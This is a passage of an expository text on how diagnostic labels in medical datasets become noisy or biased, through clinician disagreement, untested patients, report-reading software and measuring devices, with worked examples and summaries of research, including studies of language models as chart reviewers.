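Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if each assigned as many positive labels as they actually did, but to patients chosen at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers read the charts of the 1,000 patients in group B from the running example.

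| | Reviewer 2: ill | Reviewer 2: not ill |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: ill | 110 | 10 |
| Reviewer 1: not ill | 10 | 870 |

The two clinicians agree on 980 of the 1,000 patients, or 98%. Each labels 12% of the patients as ill, so chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.789. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.91, which most researchers would call excellent.

But 200 of these patients are truly ill. Even if every positive label is correct, each reviewer has found only 120 of them, and both have missed the same 70. Suppose that in group A each reviewer labels 180 patients as ill, and they agree on 170 of these. They again agree on 98% of all patients, and kappa is 0.93. The reviewers look about equally reliable in the two groups, although each misses 10% of the ill patients in group A and 40% in group B. A third reviewer who settles the 20 disagreements in group B can raise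 the number found to at most 130, because nobody rechecks the charts the first two agreed on.

Reviewers can share an error because they trained in the same place, because the notes leave out the same symptoms, or because they saw the same hint. In *A diagnostic accuracy study validating cardiovascular ICD-9-CM codes in healthcare administrative databases*, two physicians reached a kappa above 0.9 on 20 test charts, but both knew the recorded diagnosis they were checking. According to the study, this caused no bias because they worked independently. But two people who see the same diagnosis may both lean towards it without talking to each other.

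Kappa also depends on how common the disease is. *Discordant identification of pediatric severe sepsis by research and clinical definitions* compared physicians' diagnoses with international criteria in 6,925 children in intensive care. The two methods agreed on 94% of the children, mainly because most had no severe sepsis by either method, but kappa was 0.57. Of the 706 children who had severe sepsis by at least one method, only 43% had it by both. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes the same effect in ratings of medical answers written by two small language models. Most of the answers were wrong, so raw agreement was high but chance-corrected agreement was lower. A lower kappa in one group of patients may therefore reflect a different rate of disease rather than worse reviewing.

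The same two reviewers can also agree closely on one condition and poorly on another. In *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time*, two research nurses tested their agreement on 50 charts before the main chart review. Across 30 conditions, kappa ranged from −0.04 (slightly worse than chance) to 1.00 (perfect agreement).

### Experts who disagree about the same patient

Sepsis is a good test of clinical judgement because applying its definition requires so much of it. For *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) sent five written cases to intensive care doctors, mostly at US academic hospitals. Each case described the whole hospital stay, so the doctors did not have to guess how the illness would develop. The 94 who completed the survey classified each case as septic shock, severe sepsis, sepsis, inflammation without infection, or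 none of these.

The doctors' agreement was poor, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.29. One patient with suspected pneumonia and a history of heart failure went on to develop shock and respiratory failure. About 34% of the doctors diagnosed this patient with septic shock, and 30% chose "none of the above". Agreement was no better among the 45 doctors who felt strongly confident in using the definitions.

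Rhee and colleagues collected 172 explanations from doctors for not diagnosing severe sepsis or septic shock, and only one showed a clear misunderstanding of the definitions. In about half, the doctor accepted that the patient had an infection but thought the organ damage was absent or too mild. In another 22%, the doctor accepted that both were present but did not think the infection had caused the damage. The survey used definitions that Sepsis-3 has since replaced, but doctors applying Sepsis-3 still have to decide whether the patient has an infection.

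Only about one in six of the doctors contacted completed the survey, so the exact figures may not be typical. The survey also did not vary the patients' race or sex within a case, so it shows that sepsis labels are noisy, but not that they are noisier or more often wrong for any group.

Agreement is not much better among other specialists. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier kappa values of 0.34 for pathologists diagnosing certain breast lesions, 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression, and 0.085 for people identifying pneumonia from X-ray reports.

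Many disagreements between clinicians are trivial. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), pairs of oncologists answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. They agreed directly on 65% of the answers, and kappa fell from 0.69 for the simplest questions to 0.57 for the most complex. A senior haematologist reviewed the disagreements. Of those the haematologist could settle, 39% were equivalent answers in different words, and only 8% were clinically significant.

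### One model for each consultant

Sylolypavan and colleagues also tested how disagreement among clinicians affects a model. Eleven intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital independently labeled the same 60 snapshots of patients on a scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severe instability of the heart and circulation). Each snapshot had six values: the doses of two drugs that support the circulation, heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, and the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing.

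The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's labels. The inputs were identical, so apart from some randomness in training, any differences between the models came from differences in the labels. The researchers ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another intensive care database. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died.

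The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and the highest was only 0.48. The models largely reproduced the consultants' rating habits. One consultant had rated 10% of the training cases as E, and the resulting model rated 11.2% of the new records as E. Another consultant had rated 1.7% as E, and the corresponding figure for that model was 1.5%. A hospital would have got a noticeably more pessimistic model if it had hired the first consultant to label its data instead of the second.

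Training on the majority vote, a common response to disagreement, worked badly here. A model trained on the vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Sylolypavan and colleagues then counted only the votes of consultants whose labels a model could reproduce well, which suggests that those consultants had applied their own rules consistently. A model trained on this smaller vote scored 0.438. The researchers recommend checking each expert's consistency before combining labels.

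Checking clinicians' judgements for consistency helps with random slips but not with label bias. A consultant who always rated women as less ill than equally sick men would be consistent, and would pass the check more easily than one who was fair but sometimes careless.

The experiment was also small, with only sixty cases, hardly any of which had an E. The scoring put the models at some disadvantage because it counted an A as a prediction that the patient would be discharged within the hour and an E as a prediction of death, although the consultants had not set out to predict these outcomes. The six inputs did not include race or sex, so the experiment cannot show whether the consultants disagreed more about some groups than others.

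### Reading images

Doctors who label images for AI can disagree widely about the same image. Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, interviewed 12 people who worked on medical imaging at Google Health. One team had asked specialists to grade photographs of the retina for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on a four-point risk scale, and some photographs received all four grades.

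The interviewees gave several reasons. Doctors do what they learned in training, and some would rather risk a false alarm while others would rather risk a missed case. Instructions can also be unclear. In one project, half the labelers read a question one way and half another, which made at least half the dataset useless. Labelers also have less information than they would in a clinic, where a doctor assessing glaucoma would know the patient's age, family history and eye pressure.

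Labelers' expectations, shaped by the images they have already seen, can also affect their labels. Developers often add diseased images to a dataset so that the model has enough examples. A doctor who notices more disease than usual may begin to doubt their diagnoses and label later images as healthy.

Freeman and colleagues did not compare groups of patients, but *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) did so for the CheXpert X-rays. It found that radiologists' uncertainty did not affect any demographic group disproportionately, and concluded that label noise probably contributed little to its model's unequal performance. But uncertainty is a poor measure of error, because a radiologist who confidently overlooks a disease expresses no doubt. Confident errors could still be more common in one group.

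### Borderline cases, local rules and missed diagnoses

When clinicians' labels conflict, the case may be hard, the clinicians may be using different rules, or some may habitually miss the disease in certain people. Each cause affects fairness differently.

Borderline patients account for much of the disagreement about sepsis. In a study by Rhee and colleagues, 96% of the doctors correctly diagnosed one unmistakable case of septic shock, but on two of the other cases they split almost evenly over whether the patient had severe sepsis. Such errors go in both directions, so asking more doctors helps. The errors become label bias if one group has more borderline patients, or if doctors resolve their doubts differently depending on who the patient is.

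Local rules can produce conflicting labels even when clinicians are sure of their diagnoses. In the study of children with sepsis, among those who had severe sepsis by either the physician's diagnosis or the international criteria, the two methods agreed in 31% of the North American cases and 85% of the South American ones. Doctors in different regions apparently define severe sepsis differently.

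Differences in hospitals' diagnostic rules can cause label bias when researchers pool their data. Suppose one hospital labels every ill patient as ill and another, with a stricter rule, labels only half. The pooled data will miss more illness in the group that relies more on the stricter hospital, even if each hospital applies its rule equally to both groups. The remedy is to use one definition at every hospital. Extra opinions from doctors at the stricter hospital would not help, because they would follow the same rule.

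Consistent underdiagnosis is harder to notice because the doctors may all agree. *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (2026) examined 3,429 participants whom a US survey of older people had classified as having dementia, and checked whether their insurance claims contained a diagnosis from around the same time. After adjustment for health and other characteristics, the odds of a timely diagnosis were 29% lower for Black participants and 39% lower for Hispanic participants than for white participants. A model trained on these claims would learn from labels that miss dementia more often in Black and Hispanic people than in white people.

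Differences in education explained about half of the gap for Black participants. The claims don't show whether a doctor examined these people and missed the dementia or nobody assessed them. The survey's own classification can also be wrong. *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* (2023) comes closer to isolating clinical judgement, because it examined how accurately clinicians distinguished Alzheimer's disease from Lewy body disease, another form of dementia. The clinicians' diagnoses were least accurate for Black participants at every stage except questionable impairment.

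### Race and the diagnosis of schizophrenia

Overdiagnosis can also bias labels. In the US, Black people are about 2.4 times as likely as white people to be diagnosed with schizophrenia, according to a meta-analysis described in *The weaponization of medicine*. This gap could reflect a real difference in how common the illness is, but surveys of the general population do not show the same pattern, as Gara and colleagues (2012) note in *Influence of Patient Race and Ethnicity on Clinical Assessment*.

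Gara and colleagues studied patients with significant mood symptoms at six US clinical sites: 241 Black, 220 white and 149 Latino. Healio's *Schizophrenia diagnoses confounded by race* (2012) reports that trained interviewers asked each patient a standard set of questions. Editors then went through the transcripts and medical records, removing names, places and any other wording that might reveal a patient's ethnicity. Two independent experts assessed the edited versions.

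The odds of a diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related disorder were 2.7 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, even after the researchers accounted for serious mood disorders. Psychiatric News' *race affects diagnosis of schizophrenia* (2012) attributes this figure to researchers who did not know the patients' race, but the abstract gives the aim as explaining diagnoses made by clinicians. If experts who did not know the patients' race also produced the gap, a reaction to race at the moment of diagnosis cannot fully explain it.

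Gara and colleagues think clinicians give too much weight to psychotic symptoms, such as hallucinations, in Black patients. *Ethnicity and Diagnosis in Patients With Affective Disorders* (2003) tested a similar idea, that these symptoms distract clinicians from an underlying mood disorder. If this is right, the same mistake biases two labels in opposite directions, because a Black patient whose severe depression is misdiagnosed as schizophrenia becomes a false positive in a dataset on schizophrenia and a false negative in a dataset on depression.

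In the meta-analysis, however, the racial gap was not significantly smaller in studies that used structured interviews, although a small effect may have gone undetected. For *Race, Gender, and Psychiatrists' Diagnosis and Treatment of Major Depression*, researchers showed psychiatrists standardized cases of an elderly patient with depression. 81% diagnosed major depression, and neither the patient's race nor gender made a significant difference. Several of the psychiatrists' answers were associated with whether they had trained in the US or abroad.

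That experiment is fairly good evidence that psychiatrists do not simply react to race, at least when diagnosing depression in old age. It is weaker evidence about ordinary consultations, because every psychiatrist received the same list of symptoms. In a clinic, the doctor has to ask the right questions and the patient has to trust the doctor enough to answer. Errors in that conversation would enter the medical record and a model's training labels, but the experiment could not detect them.

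### Labels extracted from reports

Software that reads doctors' reports adds its own errors to those the doctors made. The CheXpert labeler, which researchers have used on several hundred thousand chest X-ray reports, follows rules written by experts. It searches for phrases that name a disease and checks whether nearby words negate it or mark it as uncertain. If it finds no disease, it labels the X-ray "No Finding", so it can miss a disease described in unexpected words and label the X-ray as normal.

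*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang et al., 2022) is one of the few studies to check these labels by patient group. The researchers selected 1,200 reports labeled "No Finding" from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection, with about 200 from each combination of sex and ethnicity. A radiologist on the team read the text of each report, without the image or any other information about the patient, and decided whether it described a normal X-ray.

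Only 64.1% of the labels were correct. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex, ethnic group, or combinations of the two, but it did differ significantly by age. It was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80, the group for whom the X-ray models also performed worst.

The age gap may be label bias, but this check can't prove it. It measured what share of "No Finding" labels were right, and that share depends on how many patients in the group have a normal X-ray. For example, the software might label 90% of normal reports and 20% of abnormal ones "No Finding" at every age. Among 1,000 young patients, of whom 600 have normal X-rays, it would apply the label correctly to 540 and wrongly to 80, so 87% of those labels would be right. Among 1,000 old patients, of whom 200 have normal X-rays, it would apply the label correctly to 180 and wrongly to 160, so only 53% would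 be right, even though the software's error rates are the same in both groups.

For the same reason, the similar results across sexes and ethnic groups do not guarantee that the error rates were equal. To find out, the radiologist would also have had to read a sample of reports that the software had not labeled "No Finding". Zhang and colleagues suggest that older patients' additional illnesses make their reports harder for both software and radiologists to label.

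In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023), Petersen, Holm and colleagues cite these labels as an example of mainly random noise that is worst in the oldest patients. They reserve "label bias" for systematic errors, while the definition used here also includes random errors if their rate is higher in one group. Distinguishing random from systematic errors is still useful because they affect a model differently.

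Zhang and colleagues also compared their model's scores with death in hospital and length of stay, two outcomes that do not depend on reading a report. Among patients whom the model considered equally likely to have a normal X-ray, those whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other" died more often and stayed longer. Length of stay also differed considerably by age. These differences might reflect biased labels, but hospitals might also care for these patients differently, or the patients might have been sicker in ways an X-ray doesn't show.

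Better software can remove only the errors made in reading the report. If the radiologist overlooked a tumour, the report will describe a normal chest, the software will assign the label "No Finding", and a person checking that label against the report will judge it correct.

### Language models as chart reviewers

Large language models can now do much of this reading, and several recent studies have compared them with clinicians. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, asked GPT-5.2 which of 17 types of neurological problem appeared in each of 100 clinical notes. It agreed with the human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

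In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate the severity of depression in 77 notes. The psychiatrists had practised together on 70 other notes, and agreement between pairs of them (kappa) was 0.77 to 0.78. GPT-4o, an older model, reached 0.85 against their average rating. An average of three ratings is steadier than any one of them and so easier to match, which means the higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4o was better than a psychiatrist.

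Language models do worse when the information they need is spread across a long chart. *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections* (2025) tested a model on 40 possible infections from intravenous lines. The model identified 16 of the 20 real infections but correctly ruled out only 7 of the other 20 cases. In 11 of its 17 errors, it had not received the part of the chart that contained the answer. When the researchers supplied the missing information, it identified 18 of the real infections and ruled out 15 of the other cases. Miranti, Keyes and colleagues found in *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* (2026) that a small model caught every infection after surgery but also flagged about 31% of the patients without one.

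The human labels in these comparisons contain errors too. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (2026) found that about 7.5% of the values that staff had routinely entered for cancer patients were wrong, so some of the model's apparent errors were corrections. Other studies may overstate a model's accuracy. Boussina and colleagues report 92% agreement between their language model and experts, but the experts were reviewing the model's decisions and may have been inclined to accept them.

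Few of these studies compare groups of patients, and those that do are mostly too small to rule out a difference. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement by race or sex, but only 27 of their 77 notes were about patients who were not white. Agreement did differ by note length, with a kappa of 0.92 for the longer notes and 0.72 for the shorter ones. If doctors write shorter notes about one group, a language model may label that group less accurately even if it does not use race.

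*Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (2026) compared models of different sizes on notes about patients with an implanted nerve stimulator. A large model had a precision of 0.95 for both men and women, and its results were also consistent across racial groups. A much smaller model had an F1 score of 0.89 for Black patients and 0.83 for Asian patients. Some groups contained very few people, so the researchers describe the comparison as exploratory.

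Another approach is to change only the patient's race or sex and see whether the model's answer changes. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) did this with 286 radiology cases, each in eight versions. GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 80.5% to 82.3% of the written cases, depending on the version, so the described race and sex made almost no difference to its accuracy.

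*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (2026) tested ten versions of commercial and open language models on ambiguous descriptions of patients. Agreement between the models (kappa) was 0.48 for Latino patients, 0.41 for white patients, 0.30 for Black patients and 0.13 for Asian patients. It was also lower for men than for women. If a developer used one of these models to label such cases, the choice of model would therefore affect the labels of Asian patients more than those of Latino patients. But these figures measure agreement, not accuracy, and some of the gap could arise because the models diagnosed eating disorders more often in some groups than in others.

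Experiments that change one word in a fixed text also miss differences in how doctors write about real patients. Testing for those differences requires real notes linked to the patients' characteristics, which researchers can't always get. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (2026) could not compare demographic groups because the organisations that controlled the data did not allow the documents to be linked to patients, for privacy reasons.

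## Patients recorded as healthy because nobody tested them

Doctors decide whom to test as well as what the findings mean. A developer who takes labels from test results therefore has to decide how to label untested patients, and usually labels them "healthy". *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) attributes this to the cost of reviewing all these patients' charts and the risk that a model trained only on tested patients might not work for anyone else. For sepsis, the label follows from the definition, under which a patient who never had a blood culture counts as free of it.

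If the test is never wrong, no healthy patient gets a positive label, and label sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom doctors tested. In the running example, doctors would have tested 180 of the 200 ill patients in group A and 120 of the 200 in group B. The records list the other 100 ill patients as healthy.

### Dropping the untested patients

The alternative is to train only on patients who have a test result. This creates what computer scientists call a selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines whose outcome is in the data. For example, doctors might test 500 patients in group A but only 250 in group B because they want stronger signs of illness before testing anyone in group B.

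| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Ill, if the untested count as healthy | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| Ill, if the developer drops the untested | 180 of 500 (36%) | 120 of 250 (48%) |

Counting the untested as healthy makes group B look healthier than group A, and dropping them makes group B look sicker. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) proves a general version of this, with police searches as the main example. It assumes that decision-makers hold one group to a different standard and act on information missing from the data. Under these assumptions, a model that sets the missing outcomes to zero inherits the decision-makers' bias, while a model trained only on the people they selected reverses it. In a hospital, the reversal might lead to more tests for group B, but the predicted risks would be much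 too high in both groups.

Excluding untested patients can also reverse a model's ranking. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of suddenly reduced blood flow to the heart. Confirming this condition requires an invasive procedure, cardiac catheterization. The researchers trained three models on emergency patients who had the procedure, using whether they received a stent or bypass operation as the label.

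They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 50%. Among catheterized patients, the AUC was 74% to 77%. For patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test, they used major cardiac events in the next 30 days as a stand-in for missed disease. In this group, the AUC was 38% to 48%, worse than guessing.

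The likely reason is that a patient with a normal ECG rarely has the procedure unless something else worries the doctor, such as the symptoms or a blood test, and these patients often have the disease. The model is given only the ECG, so it learns to associate a normal one with disease. The effect was clearest for unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal. Schubert and colleagues trained a model to detect it in Chinese patients who had all had the procedure, then applied it to the untested American patients. Of the patients with the lowest tenth of scores, 34.3% had a major cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of those with the highest tenth. Models trained to detect heart attacks did much better, with an AUC of 68% to 71%.

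### Two kinds of unequal testing

Chang and colleagues use the term disparate censorship when overall testing rates differ between groups, and undertesting when the rates differ between patients at equal risk. Write T = 1 for a patient who had the test, and r for the patient's risk of disease given the recorded characteristics:

- disparate censorship: P(T = 1 | G = A) ≠ P(T = 1 | G = B)
- undertesting of group B relative to group A: ∫ max(0, P(T = 1 | r, G = A) − P(T = 1 | r, G = B)) dr > 0

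The integral adds up the gaps in testing rate only at the levels of risk where doctors test group B less. Two groups can therefore each be undertested relative to the other if doctors test one less at low risk and the other less at high risk.

Disparate censorship and undertesting can each occur alone. In this invented example, high-risk patients have a 40% chance of disease and low-risk patients a 5% chance. The last two rows are alternative versions of group B.

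| Patients tested | High risk | Low risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 of 500 (80%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 500 of 1,000 |
| Group B, if mostly low risk | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 320 of 1,000 |
| Group B, if mostly high risk | 480 of 800 (60%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 500 of 1,000 |

If group B is mostly low risk and doctors test patients at the same risk equally often, they test a smaller share of group B than of group A. This is disparate censorship without undertesting. If group B is mostly high risk and doctors test half of each group, a patient in group B is less likely to be tested than a patient in group A at the same risk. This is undertesting without disparate censorship, and comparing overall testing rates would miss it.

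Equal treatment can still produce biased labels, as with the mild and severe cases earlier. If doctors test ill and healthy patients at the same rate at each level of risk, they find 165 of the 225 ill patients in group A, or 73%, but only 72 of the 120 in the mostly low-risk group B, or 60%.

### Testing rates at two hospitals

Chang and colleagues looked for disparate censorship in MIMIC-IV, a widely used database from a Boston hospital that includes 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients. White patients had significantly higher rates for seven of nine common tests. Staff took blood cultures in 15.2% of white patients' admissions and 13.0% of Black patients'. They ordered a basic metabolic panel, a routine set of blood measurements, in 71.3% and 63.7% of admissions, respectively. These are overall rates, so they cannot establish that Black patients were undertested.

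*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) paired emergency visits at the same Boston hospital and at one in Michigan, matching Black and white patients of the same age and sex who had the same complaint and triage urgency score. In Boston, matching reduced the racial gap in rates of complete blood count testing from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. After matching, white patients had blood cultures in 10.3% of visits and Black patients in 9.5%. Black patients were tested more often for troponin, a marker of heart damage (19.3% against 17.2%). The Michigan results were similar.

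Most of the original gap in blood counts therefore probably reflected differences in age, complaint and urgency. The rest may reflect undertesting, or differences in risk between people of the same age with the same complaint. Matching could also hide undertesting if triage staff underrate the urgency of Black patients' illnesses, but the analysis gave similar results without the urgency score, which makes this less of a concern.

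### Whether the untested are healthy

Undertesting does not make labels wrong if the untested patients are healthy. Suppose doctors test every ill patient in both groups, and also test many healthy people in group A. Group B is undertested by the definition above, but every label is correct, and its members have avoided some unnecessary tests. Chang and colleagues accept this point and focus on undertesting that leads to missed cases.

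Evidence on heart attack testing points to both wasted tests and missed illness. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared doctors' testing decisions with a model's predictions of risk. Doctors tested patients at predictably low risk, who did not benefit, and left untested patients at predictably high risk, who went on to suffer adverse events, including death. The doctors might have had good reasons that the data do not record. But an earlier version of the study used differences in how often triage teams test, and found that more testing greatly reduced adverse events, though only in high-risk patients.

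In the ECG study, 12.7% of the 65,854 untested emergency visits were also followed by a major cardiac event within 30 days. Some of these events were unrelated to missed disease, but a dataset that labels all these patients healthy is almost certainly wrong about many of them. The figures are not broken down by race or sex, so they are evidence of missed illness but not yet of label bias.

### When missing tests make a model unfair

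In their 2022 article, Chang and colleagues also worked out when undertesting makes a model perform worse for one group than for another, and checked their conclusions in simulations. A simulated patient is ill if a risk score based on ten characteristics exceeds 5. Doctors test everyone whose score is above a threshold, plus a random 5% of the people below it. The threshold ranges from 5 to 7 and can differ between groups. The test is always right. The researchers trained each model on 2,000 patients, evaluated it on 20,000 others, and repeated this 100 times.

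Suppose first that the groups have the same characteristics and that these carry the same risk. A model that is not given a patient's group cannot treat the undertested group differently, so it underestimates risk equally in both. Its performance is then the same for both groups, even though the labels are biased.

This reassurance fails if the model has information about group membership. In one set of simulations with identical groups, raising the testing threshold for one group from 5 to 7 lowered the model's AUC for that group from 97.6% to 83.4%, while its AUC for the other group stayed at 97.7%. The model must have had some information about group membership, since it would otherwise have performed equally well in both groups.

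In practice, groups usually differ in their characteristics. One may have higher blood pressure, for example, even if a given blood pressure is equally dangerous in both. The effect of undertesting then depends on whether doctors undertest the group with more high-risk patients or the one with fewer. Suppose the lower-risk group makes up 80% of patients with a score of 6 and 40% of those with a score of 6.5, and all of these patients are ill. If doctors test only the lower-risk group at these scores, the records show illness in 80% of patients at 6 and 40% at 6.5, so the model learns to rank the sicker patients, those at 6.5, lower. If doctors test only the higher-risk group, the records show 20% and 60%, which are both too low but in the right order.

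The simulations showed the same pattern. With all ill patients tested, the AUCs of the two groups differed by 0.7 percentage points. Raising the testing threshold to 7 for the higher-risk group increased the difference to 5.0 points, compared with only 1.0 point when the threshold was raised for the lower-risk group instead. Undertesting the higher-risk group also reduced the AUC in both groups, to 85% in one and 90% in the other, so predictions became worse even for the group that doctors had tested properly.

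The same characteristics can also carry different risks in different groups. Women and men, for example, can have different symptoms of a heart attack. Undertesting need not create a gap if doctors still rank patients within each group correctly by risk, because a stricter threshold for testing misses the lowest-risk cases first. But if doctors judge women by symptoms typical of men, they may miss some of the women at highest risk, and a model trained on the results will learn to rank women's risk incorrectly.

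To simulate this, the researchers changed how four of the ten characteristics affected risk in one group, while doctors kept testing by the original rule. With a threshold of 5 for everyone, the largest change reduced that group's AUC from 97.6% to 84.4%. With a threshold of 7 for that group, the AUC was 71.0%. A uniform testing rule can therefore produce a gap if it suits one group better than the other. But part of the gap may have arisen because the model had to learn two different patterns from the same amount of data.

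The mathematics assumes that tests make no mistakes, that doctors follow a sharp threshold, and that the recorded characteristics include every direct cause of the disease. The first two assumptions are false in practice, and the ECG study shows that the third can be badly wrong.

### The feedback loop

If a hospital uses a model's scores to decide whom to test, a biased model can produce data that seem to confirm it. Low scores for group B lead to fewer tests, the next dataset contains fewer of the group's cases, and a model retrained on that dataset gives low scores again. Suppose the hospital in the running example has enough tests to find 300 ill patients a year and divides the tests between the groups in proportion to recorded illness. It will find 180 ill patients in group A and 120 in group B every year, although each group has 200 ill patients. The gap stays the same under this rule,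 but it would grow if the hospital tested only people above a score threshold that few members of group B reached.

The evidence for this loop comes from modeling, and Chang and colleagues present the loop as a hypothesis. Observing it would require following a hospital through at least one round of testing and retraining. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026) notes that, in earlier theory, whether biased data lead to a vicious cycle depends on how decisions affect people's welfare and the labels the hospital observes.

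A good model can also look bad once doctors act on its predictions. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, used Stanford hospital records to simulate models that advise doctors against ordering laboratory tests whose results are predictable. When doctors follow the advice, the easy cases disappear from the data. The AUC measured on the remaining tests was up to 20% below the true figure, so a hospital might withdraw a model that was working well. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated treatments had a similar effect. When a warning led to treatment that prevented the illness, the warning looked like a false alarm.

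Corbin and colleagues suggest withholding a small share of the alerts at random. If the hospital withholds 5%, each test done because an alert was withheld counts 20 times in the evaluation, to represent the tests that the other alerts prevented. This recovered the true performance in their simulations. A hospital worried about undertesting could similarly test a small random sample of patients with low scores, if the test is safe and cheap enough.

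### Estimating the missing results

Corrections for known error rates are of little use when nobody knows how many ill patients went untested. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, instead treat each missing result as unknown and estimate it. They use expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between filling in missing values and refitting a model to the completed data:

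1. Train a model to predict illness, using only the tested patients. Train a second model to predict each patient's chance of having the test, using the patient's characteristics and group.
2. Give each tested patient the actual result as a label. Give each untested patient the first model's current estimate, such as 0.3.
3. Retrain the first model on everyone, with a penalty that depends on these labels and on the chance of a test.
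4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

For each patient, the model in step 3 tries to minimize

ℓ(q, p) + q × ℓ(L, p × t)

where q is the label from step 2, p is the new estimate of risk, L is the recorded label and t is the chance of a test. The function ℓ, called cross-entropy, measures how badly a prediction fits a label. Untested patients have L = 0, so the second term pushes their estimates down, most strongly where a test was likely. Take two untested patients who both have an estimate of 0.3. If one had a 90% chance of a test, the best new estimate for that patient alone is about 0.24. If the other had a 10% chance, it is about 0.29. Patients in an undertested group tend to have a lower chance of a test, so the method reduces their estimates less.

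In simulations where doctors tested a quarter of all patients, the new method had a median AUC of 78.7%. Counting untested patients as healthy gave 65.7%, and dropping them gave 81.5%. But dropping them was much less reliable. Across different patterns of illness, its AUC fell as low as 62.3%, while the new method's never fell below 76.8%. The new method also had the smallest typical difference between the groups. When doctors tested very few patients, no method reduced this difference well, and when they tested most patients, dropping the rest was enough.

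Chang and Wiens then used intensive care records of 5,301 Black and white patients to predict who would soon develop sepsis. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded outcomes as true and hid some of them according to simulated testing rules. The method's AUC was 62.0%, compared with 59.3% for the best alternative and 63.3% for a model trained on all the outcomes. Three of the eight alternatives had a smaller difference between the groups, but one of them ranked patients worse than guessing.

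The method therefore came close to the best achievable result on a hard task, but its developers simulated the testing decisions in both experiments. They assumed that a patient's group affects testing but not illness once the model knows the patient's other characteristics, which excludes cases like the differing heart attack symptoms. They also assumed that doctors do not act on unrecorded signs of illness. Schubert and colleagues did not test this method, but they tried to correct their simulated ranking by giving more weight to tested patients who resembled the untested. This worked only when the weights used the doctors' hidden information as well as the model's inputs. Expectation-maximization starts from a model trained on tested patients, so it may well fail too when doctors use information the model lacks.

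Other methods use outside knowledge. The statistical model in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) uses the known prevalence of a disease and assumes that doctors choose whom to test by risk, except when certain patient characteristics influence them. If researchers knew that 20% of group B was ill, they could infer that 80 of its untested members were ill, but not which ones. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) is more cautious and puts an upper bound on the error that a selected sample could cause.

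*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines a related problem in predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. For patients whose outcome is uncertain, the evaluation relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened if they had been treated differently. These guesses can supply labels that no test could provide, but they reintroduce the errors of clinical judgement.

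## Labels that depend on measuring devices

A patient who is tested can still get the wrong label if the device is inaccurate. When the inaccuracy depends on skin colour, body size or the hospital's equipment, it can bias the labels even if doctors test and treat everyone alike. The pulse oximeter is the best-studied example, because hospitals can often compare its readings with a more accurate measurement, the oxygen saturation of blood from an artery.

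### How an oximeter estimates oxygen

Oxygen saturation is the share of haemoglobin, the protein that makes blood red, that is carrying oxygen. Haemoglobin absorbs more red light and less infrared light when it has no oxygen. Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, explain how the device uses this difference:

1. Two LEDs shine red and infrared light into the finger, and a sensor measures the light that comes back out.
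2. Each heartbeat pushes fresh blood into the finger, which briefly changes the signal. For each colour, the oximeter divides this pulsing part by the steady part.
3. It divides the result for red by the result for infrared to get a ratio, R.
4. It converts R into a saturation, using a curve based on experiments.

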